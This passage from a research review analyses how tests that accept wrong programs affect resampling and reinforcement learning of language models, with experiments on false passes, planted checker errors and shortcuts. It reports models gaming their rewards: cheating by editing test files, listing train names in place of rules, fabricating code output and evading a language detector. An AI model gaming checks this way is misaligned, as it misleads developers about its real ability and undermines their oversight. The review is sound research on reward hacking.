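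The advantage shrank to 6.7 points when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and to 0.6 points when it accepted 5%. A task leaves the queue once the checker accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is right. When the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, a hopeless task gets a false pass within 16 attempts 56% of the time. Taking tasks in turn also stops spending attempts on hopeless tasks, but only because it wrongly marks them as solved.

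Bae proves that false passes don't change the best order, which is still to start with the tasks the model is most likely to solve. Bae's analysis includes no penalty for false passes. Adding a penalty k for each one keeps the same order if the checker accepts the same share u of wrong answers on every task. But a task is then worth attempting only if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds ku / (1 + ku). With u = 5%, this threshold is about 5% at k = 1 and 17% at k = 4.

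### What has changed for stronger models

Small models are now accurate enough for resampling to close some gaps it could not close in 2024. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models eight attempts at each task and a larger model from the same family one attempt. For each task, they submitted the passing program to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token. The table gives accuracy on the stronger EvalPlus tests.

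| Model | Attempts | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 87.5% | 74.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8 | 89.4% | 77.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1 | 85.1% | 77.9% |

This is consistent with the 2024 result, which rules out a weaker model catching up only when the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy exceeds the weaker model's precision. The 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the larger one on both collections and was faster. The 3-billion-parameter model fell short on MBPP. Galanti and colleagues submitted a program even when none passed, so their results don't show how many attempts would be best for a developer who has the option of shipping nothing.

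Tests miss a larger share of stronger models' mistakes. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. If the weak model is correct on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 85%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

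That advantage could disappear on harder tasks. If the strong model were correct on only 10% of attempts and the tests still missed 31% of its mistakes, about 74% of its passing programs would be wrong. The model would then need k below about 0.36 to break even.

On repository tasks, 74% to 86% of current agents' passing patches survived the SWE-ABS tests. If these shares roughly equal precision, shipping every passing patch breaks even at a k of about 2.8 for the lowest agent and 6.1 for the highest. Patches from retrying tasks that an agent has already failed would probably have lower precision, so their break-even k would be lower.

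None of the three 2026 papers on resampling penalizes false passes. Bae also leaves open whether the measured gains carry over to frontier models. The best number of attempts for today's strongest agents is therefore uncertain. Developers would have to estimate it on their own tasks by measuring how precision changes among programs that pass only after several failures.

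## Why can gradient training lower correctness when exact optimization does not?

Exact reweighting multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so correct programs keep their share of the passes. Gradient training instead favors the passing programs that the model already writes most often. It also changes the model's behavior on many tasks at once, so rewarding a wrong program on one task can make correct programs less likely on another. Either effect can lower correctness while the pass rate rises, even when the tests accept every correct program and all passing programs earn the same reward.

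### Gradient ascent on three programs

Suppose there is one task and a base policy that writes a correct program with probability 0.2, a false pass with probability 0.3, and a rejected program with probability 0.5. The policy stores a number for each program, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(logit of y) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the three programs.

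Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the average test reward. Raising a program's logit slightly takes probability from the other two programs, and the average reward changes at a rate equal to the program's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. The three logits therefore change at these rates:

- correct program: π_correct × (1 − J_test)
- false pass: π_false × (1 − J_test)
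- rejected program: −π_rejected × J_test

The logarithm of π_false / π_correct is the difference between the first two logits, so it changes at the rate

(π_false − π_correct) × (1 − J_test).

At the start this is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the false pass pulls ahead. It earns the same reward as the correct program, but the policy writes it more often, so training reinforces it more often. As its lead grows, so does the difference in reinforcement. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that among options with equal, maximal reward, the ratio of a more likely option's probability to a less likely one's keeps rising throughout training.

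Two quantities stay constant during training, and together they determine its path. One is the sum of the logits, because the three rates above add up to zero. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes this property as a zero-sum game among actions. The other is the difference between the two passing programs' values of exp(−logit), because both values fall at the same rate, (1 − J_test) / Z.

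If the starting logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, exp(−logit) is 5 for the correct program and 3.33 for the false pass, a difference of 1.67. Call the false pass's value v. Before division by Z, the weights of the three programs are then

- correct program: 1 / (v + 1.67)
- false pass: 1 / v
- rejected program: 0.03 × v × (v + 1.67)

where 0.03 is the product of the three starting probabilities. Training lowers v from 3.33 toward 0. At v = 1.61, for example, the weights are 0.305, 0.621 and 0.158. Dividing by their sum gives a correctness of 0.28 and a pass rate of 0.85. The table follows the path further and compares it with exact reweighting at the same pass rates.

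| Pass rate | Correctness, gradient ascent | False-pass rate, gradient ascent | Correctness, exact reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

At first both passing programs gain probability from the rejected one, so correctness rises, peaking at a pass rate of about 0.85. By then few rejected programs remain, and the false pass gains probability mostly from the correct program. As v approaches 0, the false pass's weight grows without limit while the correct program's weight can't exceed 0.6, so correctness approaches 0. Exact reweighting of the same policy ends with correctness at 0.40.

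Correctness takes much longer to fall than to rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, it peaks after about 60 updates and doesn't return to its starting value of 0.20 until about update 410. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which speeds up the later part of the path without changing the path itself. With large groups of samples, correctness would return to its starting value after about 3.6 times as many updates as it took to peak, rather than about 7 times.

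### Which program wins

By the same rule, gradient training can do better than exact optimization when the correct program starts out more likely than the false pass. If their starting probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, correctness reaches 0.82 at a pass rate of 0.99 and tends to 1, whereas exact reweighting stops at 0.60.

A very small lead has almost no effect. If the false pass starts with probability 0.251 and the correct program with 0.249, the false pass becomes twice as likely as the correct program only when the pass rate exceeds 0.99999. Training would normally stop long before that.

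When each program has its own logit, gradient ascent favors the passing program that starts with the highest probability, even if correct programs are more probable in total. Suppose a policy writes four different correct programs with probability 0.1 each and one false pass with probability 0.2. Exact reweighting would end with a correctness of 0.67, because correct programs have a total probability of 0.4, twice that of the false pass. But gradient ascent drives correctness to 0, because the false pass has the largest logit. A task with many valid solutions and one obvious shortcut is therefore more vulnerable than the base policy's precision suggests.

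A language model's probabilities for similar programs depend on many of the same parameters, so the competition is probably between broader methods rather than individual programs. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) groups answers into recurring "reasoning modes" and models GRPO as a competition among them. In this model, the rewarded mode with the highest starting probability eventually takes all the probability.

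Rad and colleagues mainly analyze checkers whose errors are random. They find that as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, this noise only slows training. A checker that accepts every correct answer meets this condition unless it also accepts every wrong one. When they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks with artificial noise, accuracy rose or fell as predicted. But in their theoretical model, a wrong program that the tests always accept is rewarded like a correct one, so it can come to dominate the AI's output.

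### Sampling and the choice of update

Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled programs, so chance can also make one accepted program more likely than another. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyzes GRPO with K samples per task and finds that the expected change in the log ratio of two accepted answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities. In a small simulation where all answers started equally likely, GRPO still collapsed onto one accepted answer, and chance determined which.

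*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the AI research group Geodesic, shows the same effect with three actions, two of which earn equal reward. Runs from the same start ended with very different mixtures of those two actions, and the mixtures varied more when batches were small and steps were large. A correct program that starts out slightly more likely than a wrong one that also passes the tests can therefore still end up less likely.

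A program that the policy writes with probability well below 1/K rarely appears in a group of K samples. For example, a program with probability 0.01 appears in less than 8% of groups of eight. A rare false pass may therefore never be reinforced, but a rare correct program may also fail to recover once a false pass dominates.

Lochab and colleagues propose a penalty that spreads probability evenly over the accepted answers. On competition math problems from AIME 2024, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to ten percentage points. But the penalty would not reliably protect correctness under one-sided tests. If the model knows one correct method and four wrong ones that pass the tests, spreading probability evenly over all five gives a correctness of 0.2.

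Other kinds of update remove the advantage of the likelier program. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its logits. Each logit then rises at a rate equal to its program's reward, regardless of how often the policy writes that program. The logits of the two passing programs rise at the same rate, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed and correctness follows the last column of the table. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives this link between natural gradients and exponential reweighting for softmax policies. Rad and colleagues obtain the same behavior from steps that maximize reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the current policy.

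Researchers disagree about which description fits GRPO. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers roughly constant, though sampling can make it drift. It finds a winner-takes-all collapse for STaR, a method that trains a model on its own accepted answers. Lochab et al. and Rad et al. find that GRPO also favors the likelier answer. Their models apply ordinary gradient steps to the logits, as in the three-program example.

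A KL penalty toward the base policy also counteracts the effect. If the three-program policy trains with such a penalty until it converges, it ends at the exactly reweighted policy, with the original ratio restored. But developers may use a weak penalty or stop early, and Moya and colleagues show that the penalty guarantees little before convergence. If the optimizer maximizes J_test − KL / β from a base pass rate of p, the false-pass rate can't move by more than √(β(1 − p) / 2). When p is 0.5, keeping this limit down to 0.1 requires a β of 0.04, and exact reweighting at that β raises the pass rate only from 0.50 to 0.51. At the same p, the limit is above 1 once β exceeds 4, so it no longer constrains the false-pass rate.

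### When correctness falls along a training run

Moya and colleagues study models whose parameters affect many programs and tasks at once. They assume that the tests are one-sided, that the tests and the mix of tasks stay fixed, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

Let q be the share of passing programs that are false passes, so that q = F / J_test = 1 − s. Correctness is then J_test × (1 − q). Proposition 3.1 states that a training run contains an earlier and a later policy, the later one with a higher pass rate but lower correctness, if and only if at some moment

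J_test × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of J_test).

The left side is the correctness lost as passing programs shift toward false passes, and the right side is the correctness gained from passing more often. For example, with a pass rate of 0.90 and q = 0.60, correctness is 0.36. When the pass rate rises by 0.01, correctness falls if q rises by more than about 0.0044.

The proof also uses the fact that, under exact gradient ascent, the pass rate rises whenever the parameters move, at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. If correctness is falling, the parameters must be moving, so the pass rate is rising at the same time.

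A growing share of false passes does not by itself satisfy the condition. In the three-program example, q grows from the first step, but correctness keeps rising until the pass rate reaches 0.85.

### Hack bias and leakage

Proposition 3.2 explains when q grows. Let u_C, u_F and u_R be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log probability of correct programs, false passes and rejected programs, respectively. Formally, each is the gradient of the logarithm of that group's total probability. When all three groups have positive probability, q grows if and only if

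(u_F − u_C) · (u_C − u_R) + q × |u_F − u_C|² > 0.

The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other.

Moya and colleagues use the name "hack bias" for the term q × |u_F − u_C|², which is never negative. False passes contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the passes, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

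They call the term (u_F − u_C) · (u_C − u_R) correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that favors correct programs over rejected ones also favors false passes over correct ones. For example, suppose rejected programs are usually very long, correct programs fairly long, and false passes short. Training the model away from rejected programs teaches it to write shorter code, which also moves it from correct programs toward false passes. If false passes were instead longer than the rejected programs, learning to write shorter code would make them less likely, and leakage would be negative.

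In the three-program example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the share of false passes grows only if q is above one half. This is the earlier rule that training favors the more likely passing program. Negative leakage protects a correct program that starts out more likely. With shared parameters, leakage can be positive, which removes this protection.

### How sharing parameters links tasks

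Suppose a model can write either a long or a short program for each of two tasks, A and B. The short program is a false pass on both tasks, while the long program is correct on A and fails the tests on B. The model writes the short program with probability 0.1 on A and 0.3 on B, so its average pass rate is 0.65 and its average correctness is 0.45. Changing one shared parameter multiplies the odds of writing the short program by the same factor on both tasks.

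Task A alone would give no gradient, because both of its programs pass. Task B rewards short programs, so training raises the shared parameter, which makes short programs more likely on both tasks. Once their odds have grown ninefold on each task, the overall pass rate is 0.90 and correctness has fallen to 0.25. Once they have grown 81-fold, the pass rate is 0.99 and correctness is 0.05. At the start of training, both terms of Proposition 3.2 are positive, with leakage at 0.17 and hack bias at 0.22.

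Exact reweighting would adjust each task separately, leaving task A unchanged and moving task B to the short program. The pass rate would then approach 1 while correctness stayed at 0.45. Gradient training lowers correctness because what the model learns on B carries over to A, where the correct program was already more likely.

Barzdukas and colleagues showed this kind of transfer in a language model, though their reward contained no errors. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A then made the model respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. Training had reinforced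 Alice's whole pattern of behavior, including her refusals of questions labeled B, which earned no reward.

Rewards on other tasks may raise the probability of false passes more than that of correct programs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) separates the effect of a task's own rewards on an answer from the effect of rewards on other tasks. The link between two answers is measured by the dot product of the gradients of their log probabilities. A program that returns an empty list can have the same text on every task, so rewarding it on one task can make it more likely on others. Correct programs differ from task to task, and in the paper's simplified model, rewarding one does not make the others more likely.

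Sharing can also suppress a false pass. Suppose the tests for a fraction a of tasks accept a certain wrong program, the model writes it equally often on every task, and all tasks are equally linked and have the same pass rate, J_test. Training reinforces the program in proportion to 1 − J_test where it passes and suppresses it in proportion to J_test where it fails, so the average effect from other tasks is proportional to a − J_test. If the program passes on 60% of tasks, training on the other tasks therefore reinforces it while the pass rate is below 0.6 and suppresses it once the pass rate is higher.

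A general shortcut can also earn more on average than solving tasks faithfully, even though all passing programs earn the same reward. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully but has a hack that always works. If the model uses one strategy for all tasks, its average reward is 0.8 with the faithful strategy and 1 with the hack. When the hack starts out rare, training first teaches the faithful strategy. But under exact gradients the model always ends up using the hack, because switching to it is the only way left to raise the reward. In this setting, a good starting point delays the fall in correctness but doesn't prevent it.

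### Experiments with known correctness

Moya and colleagues first tested their analysis on contextual bandits, simple learning problems in which a policy sees a prompt, chooses one response and receives a reward. They used eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 false passes and 16 rejected ones. The policy computed each response's logit from four features, using the same parameters for every prompt. They could therefore calculate exact gradients, and they knew which responses were correct.

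Every run started from a pass rate of two thirds. The researchers varied the starting share of false passes, which changes hack bias, and the features of the rejected responses, which changes leakage.

| Starting share of false passes | Hack bias at start | Leakage at start | Correctness as the pass rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | rose |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | fell |
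| 0.3 | 1.2 | +1 | rose briefly, then fell |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −3 | rose |

The first three rows show that false passes don't always cause correctness to fall. With leakage at −1, the share of false passes grows at the start only if it is above one quarter. The three runs that began with a share of 0.3 had the same starting pass rate and correctness, but ended differently because of the rejected responses. Knowing the base policy's precision exactly is therefore not enough to predict whether correctness will rise or fall.

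A small neural network that learned its own features gave the same three outcomes for starting shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Replacing the continuous path with separate gradient steps changed the pass rate and correctness by only about 0.01, even at the largest step size tested. These checks used exact gradients, so they don't cover sampling noise.

### A language model that learned to copy a hint

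The language-model experiment used sampled gradients and an ordinary optimizer, so it did not meet the assumption of exact gradient flow. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table in the prompt, to produce a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits, so it never rejected a correct answer but accepted any well-formed answer with the right ending. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that passed.

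Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct answers, 30% were copied hints and 40% were rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty, sampling eight answers to each of two prompts per round. On new prompts, the average share of accepted answers over five runs rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in every run. When the demonstrations were instead 40% correct answers, 40% copied hints and 20% rejected answers, the share of correct answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

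Exact reweighting of the same starting model could not have lowered its correctness. But the experiment does not show how often ordinary training causes such a collapse, because the researchers taught the model to copy hints before GRPO began, put a usable hint in every prompt, and chose a checker that ignored ten of the twelve digits. When GRPO started, copied hints and other false passes already made up 39.1% of all answers, while correct answers made up 30.5%.

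That lead explains only a small part of the fall. In the three-program model, a policy with these starting probabilities would still be correct about 27% of the time at a pass rate of 99.4%. Shared parameters probably account for much of the difference, because copying the hint is a single behavior that earns reward on every prompt, while a correct answer requires six separate replacements. Sampling noise and the optimizer's large steps may also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

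## What happened when models were trained on tests that accept wrong programs?

The harm ranged from undetectable to severe. Ordinary bugs that slipped past the tests for short Python tasks made no detectable difference to what models learned, but some errors planted in an arithmetic checker cut accuracy almost to zero. The most likely explanation is that the arithmetic checker rewarded one shortcut on every problem, while the Python tests rewarded many unrelated mistakes. However, none of the experiments tested this difference separately.

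### Ordinary bugs in short Python tasks

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. In five runs, the model earned reward for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In another five, it earned reward for passing the extra tests that the EvalPlus project generated for the same tasks, about 105 per task. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps, with no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, and a margin of 1.5 percentage points for a meaningful difference, before any of these runs.

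Zhang then scored the models with extra tests on 292 new tasks from MBPP and HumanEval. The models trained on extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Scoring with extra tests should, if anything, favor those models, so the small gap is stronger evidence that training on extra tests helped little.

The models trained on the original tests nevertheless earned 8.37 points more reward during training. This advantage disappeared on new tasks, so a developer who judged progress by training reward would have overrated these models.

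The share of rewarded programs that were false passes barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, the share fell slightly for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and stayed flat for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It also did not grow in new 800-step runs with both models, though a four-point rise would have gone undetected in the Llama runs about 63% of the time. If the share stays constant, correctness rises in proportion to the pass rate, as it does under exact reweighting.

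A measurement that took little compute predicted, before training, where false passes would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this "leakiness" score and the share of false passes during training was 0.80, where 1 means both put the tasks in the same order. It was 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models. On the 77 training tasks that the score flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

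The untrained models already made most of these mistakes. For nine of the 11 persistent errors Zhang examined, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

In about 12% of the groups that contained a passing program, every passing program was a false pass, so GRPO gave positive scores only to wrong programs. But the model did not converge on a single wrong program. For the largest persistent error, all 55 programs that Zhang verified as wrong were different.

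### How many of the false passes were real bugs?

These figures count a program as a false pass if it passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. The extra tests are sometimes wrong too, so Zhang audited all 2,821 such programs from the first model's runs. Only 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The interval is wide because the errors cluster in a limited number of tasks.

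Most of the others failed because of flaws in the extra tests or the software that ran them. Some tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, or demanded one particular convention. Some programs ran out of time or memory. The share of real bugs was 68.84% under the first version of Zhang's audit rules, and it fell with each revision as Zhang recognized more of these flaws. The shares for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%, but Zhang audited the second less thoroughly.

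Real bugs therefore made up about 7% of the first model's rewarded programs, rather than 15%. Part of the 8.37-point difference in training reward came from extra tests that rejected correct programs. So the experiment compares two imperfect suites and can't show exactly how much a model would gain from a perfect one.

Zhang also looked for harm on the 47 new MBPP tasks whose original tests were leaky. The models trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher on these tasks. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference, and the difference was reversed for the deepseek model, so this is weak evidence of harm on such tasks.

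### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers knew every correct answer, so they could track the true reward throughout training. They trained two base models for 500 steps. At each step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new problems. The table shows accuracy on further problems of the same kind.

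| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
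| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors and systematic wrongful rejections as a delay, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13 points behind after 500 steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports an accuracy gap on GSM8K that persisted even with much more computation, contrary to Rad and colleagues' prediction that random errors only slow learning.

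Systematic wrongful rejections do little lasting damage if the model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false passes were much more harmful. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers to a problem then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from and accuracy plateaued.

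Models rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the start of an answer and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and made up its output. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of problems at least once, nearly as many as the model trained with the perfect checker (91.0%). The one trained with "python" solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training. The "Certainly" model had kept its original ability and mainly missed out on improvement.

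### When a trigger causes a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage to predict which outcome the trigger would cause. They scored each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem, as GRPO does, but used the true reward. The conditional advantage is the average score of the answers that contain the trigger.

Suppose two of four answers are right, and right answers score +1 while wrong ones score −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +1/3. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, it is −1/3. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

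The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table shows four of these runs.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

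Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did little harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first.

For code, this suggests that a false pass is most dangerous when it rewards an approach that replaces writing correct programs. A model that learned to write lookup tables would stop writing algorithms, but one that often failed to handle the same unusual input would still write nearly correct programs.

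### A smaller error that did more harm

The near-miss checker accepted wrong answers above and below the right one. Egashira and colleagues also tried checkers that accepted wrong answers only above it or only below it. Both accepted fewer wrong answers than the original checker, but true reward ended lower, especially for OLMo.

The researchers' explanation is that such a checker pushes the model toward answers that are too high or too low. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110. A model whose answers vary by a few units in either direction does best if they center on 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the model does best if its answers center on 105, so it is rarely exactly right. Choosing between two checkers by the share of wrong answers each accepts before training can therefore be misleading.

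How consistently the error occurs also matters. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger, because a wrong answer with it earned an average reward of 0.5, while a correct arithmetic answer always earned 1. A fixed test suite lacks this protection because it accepts the same wrong program every time.

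A shortcut also has no effect if the model never tries it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training and learned about as well as it did with a perfect checker.

### Alternating with a true verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether using a perfect checker on some training steps would help. For near misses and "Certainly", using it on one step in ten removed the plateau and left only a delay. For "python", using it that often only slowed the collapse, but using it on one step in two prevented it.

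In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so it no longer influenced training. All the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.

### Repository tasks

Zhang and colleagues, who audited SWE-Gym, also trained Qwen3.5-9B on several versions of its tasks. Each version had 512 tasks, and they did three training runs of 80 GRPO steps on each. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks whose repositories did not appear in training.

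| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, minus those the base model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audit mainly removed tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than those trained on the original set, which was the same size and about as difficult.

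Leaving out the tasks that the base model never solved did not have this benefit. Those tasks had hardly affected training, because all eight attempts usually failed and GRPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards. The filter kept the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the mixed groups. In one group for the pandas warning task, all eight patches added the warning. The two that used the developers' exact sentence passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed, so the update taught the model to reproduce the sentence.

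Removing misleading rewards may explain only part of the gain. The model could eventually solve the hardest tasks in the audited set, so they contributed more to training than the hardest original tasks did. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

To study false passes, Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 of the audited tasks. These caught 25% of the false passes in a sample of patches from training. Scores fell by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and rose by 1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs.

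Training reward on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, mostly because the grading was stricter. When the researchers applied the new tests to patches from runs that had never used them, reward fell by nearly as much. In the two runs they compared, training on the new tests raised the rate of passing them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points. False passes did not become more common in the runs without the new tests. Throughout training, those tests would have rejected about 19% of these runs' passing patches on the 143 tasks.

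The experiment found no detectable change in the benchmark pass rate. This doesn't establish whether correctness improved, because a model that replaced its false passes with correct fixes would get the same score.

### Evidence that stronger tests helped

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a benefit from strengthening the tests. They used an AI agent to audit 17,861 repository tasks from three collections, and on 5,351 of them a plausible wrong patch earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these, requiring every new check to accept the reference fix and follow from the issue or established public behavior. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of the tasks, with either the original or the stronger tests.

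The model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps of training with the stronger tests, but never above 55.5% in 350 steps with the original tests. This comparison had much more room to show an effect than the SWE-Gym one, because the original tests for every task had accepted a wrong patch. But most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use a single run per condition, and outcomes can vary greatly between runs. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), training against a language-model judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs.

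The training method may also have made false passes more harmful. It permanently removed a task once all eight attempts at it passed. By step 250, it had removed 40.9% of tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the stronger ones. It probably removed some tasks because of false passes, so the model stopped practicing on problems it had not really solved. That could lower the model's score even if it never learned a shortcut.

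Abrich cites another experiment, from an anonymous paper on "dose–response", in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive reduced true capability by 7 points. Abrich gives only this result, so it does not help decide between explanations.

### Shortcuts that avoid the task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a shortcut that works on every task. They gave models descriptions of trains, labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker tested only whether the answer produced the right labels, so it also accepted a list of the eastbound trains by name. A stricter checker renamed the trains first, which made such lists fail without affecting real rules.

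The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker and one with the stricter checker. In the run with the simple checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The simple checker's reward then kept rising, while true performance, as measured by the stricter checker, leveled off but did not fall. The gap between the two rewards reached about 3.5 on a scale of 10. No gap appeared in the run with the stricter checker.

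Helff and colleagues found the same shortcut in some released models. OLMo-3 32B used it on none of 1,000 tasks, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it on 13. GPT-5 mini used it on no tasks at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts occurred on the harder half of the tasks.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined how a shortcut gets started. A model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It could edit both its solution file and the test file, so it could also earn reward by changing the target or making the test always succeed. The researchers could calculate the true reward exactly. Such edits are reward tampering rather than false passes, but the experiment shows how reinforcement learning can spread a shortcut that earns full reward.

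Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The others were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated, before reinforcement learning. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, eventually cheated on 80% to 90% of problems during training. As cheating spread, some models solved fewer problems honestly. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated despite seeing the same examples.

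In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on mixtures of 2,000 solutions, with cheating solutions making up 5%, 10% or 20%. All three models began cheating latest with the 5% mixture. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters ended up cheating about 19% of the time with that mixture and about half the time with the other two. But a Llama model of similar size reached about 80% with every mixture.

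### Why did the results differ?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so explanations that compare them are inferences.

| Experiment | What earned false rewards | Parameters | Steps | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | many different bugs | 1–1.5 billion | 400–800 | none detected |
| Zhang and colleagues | many different wrong patches | 9 billion | 80 | benchmarks could not show it |
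| Liu and colleagues | many different wrong patches | 4 billion | 350 | lower benchmark score |
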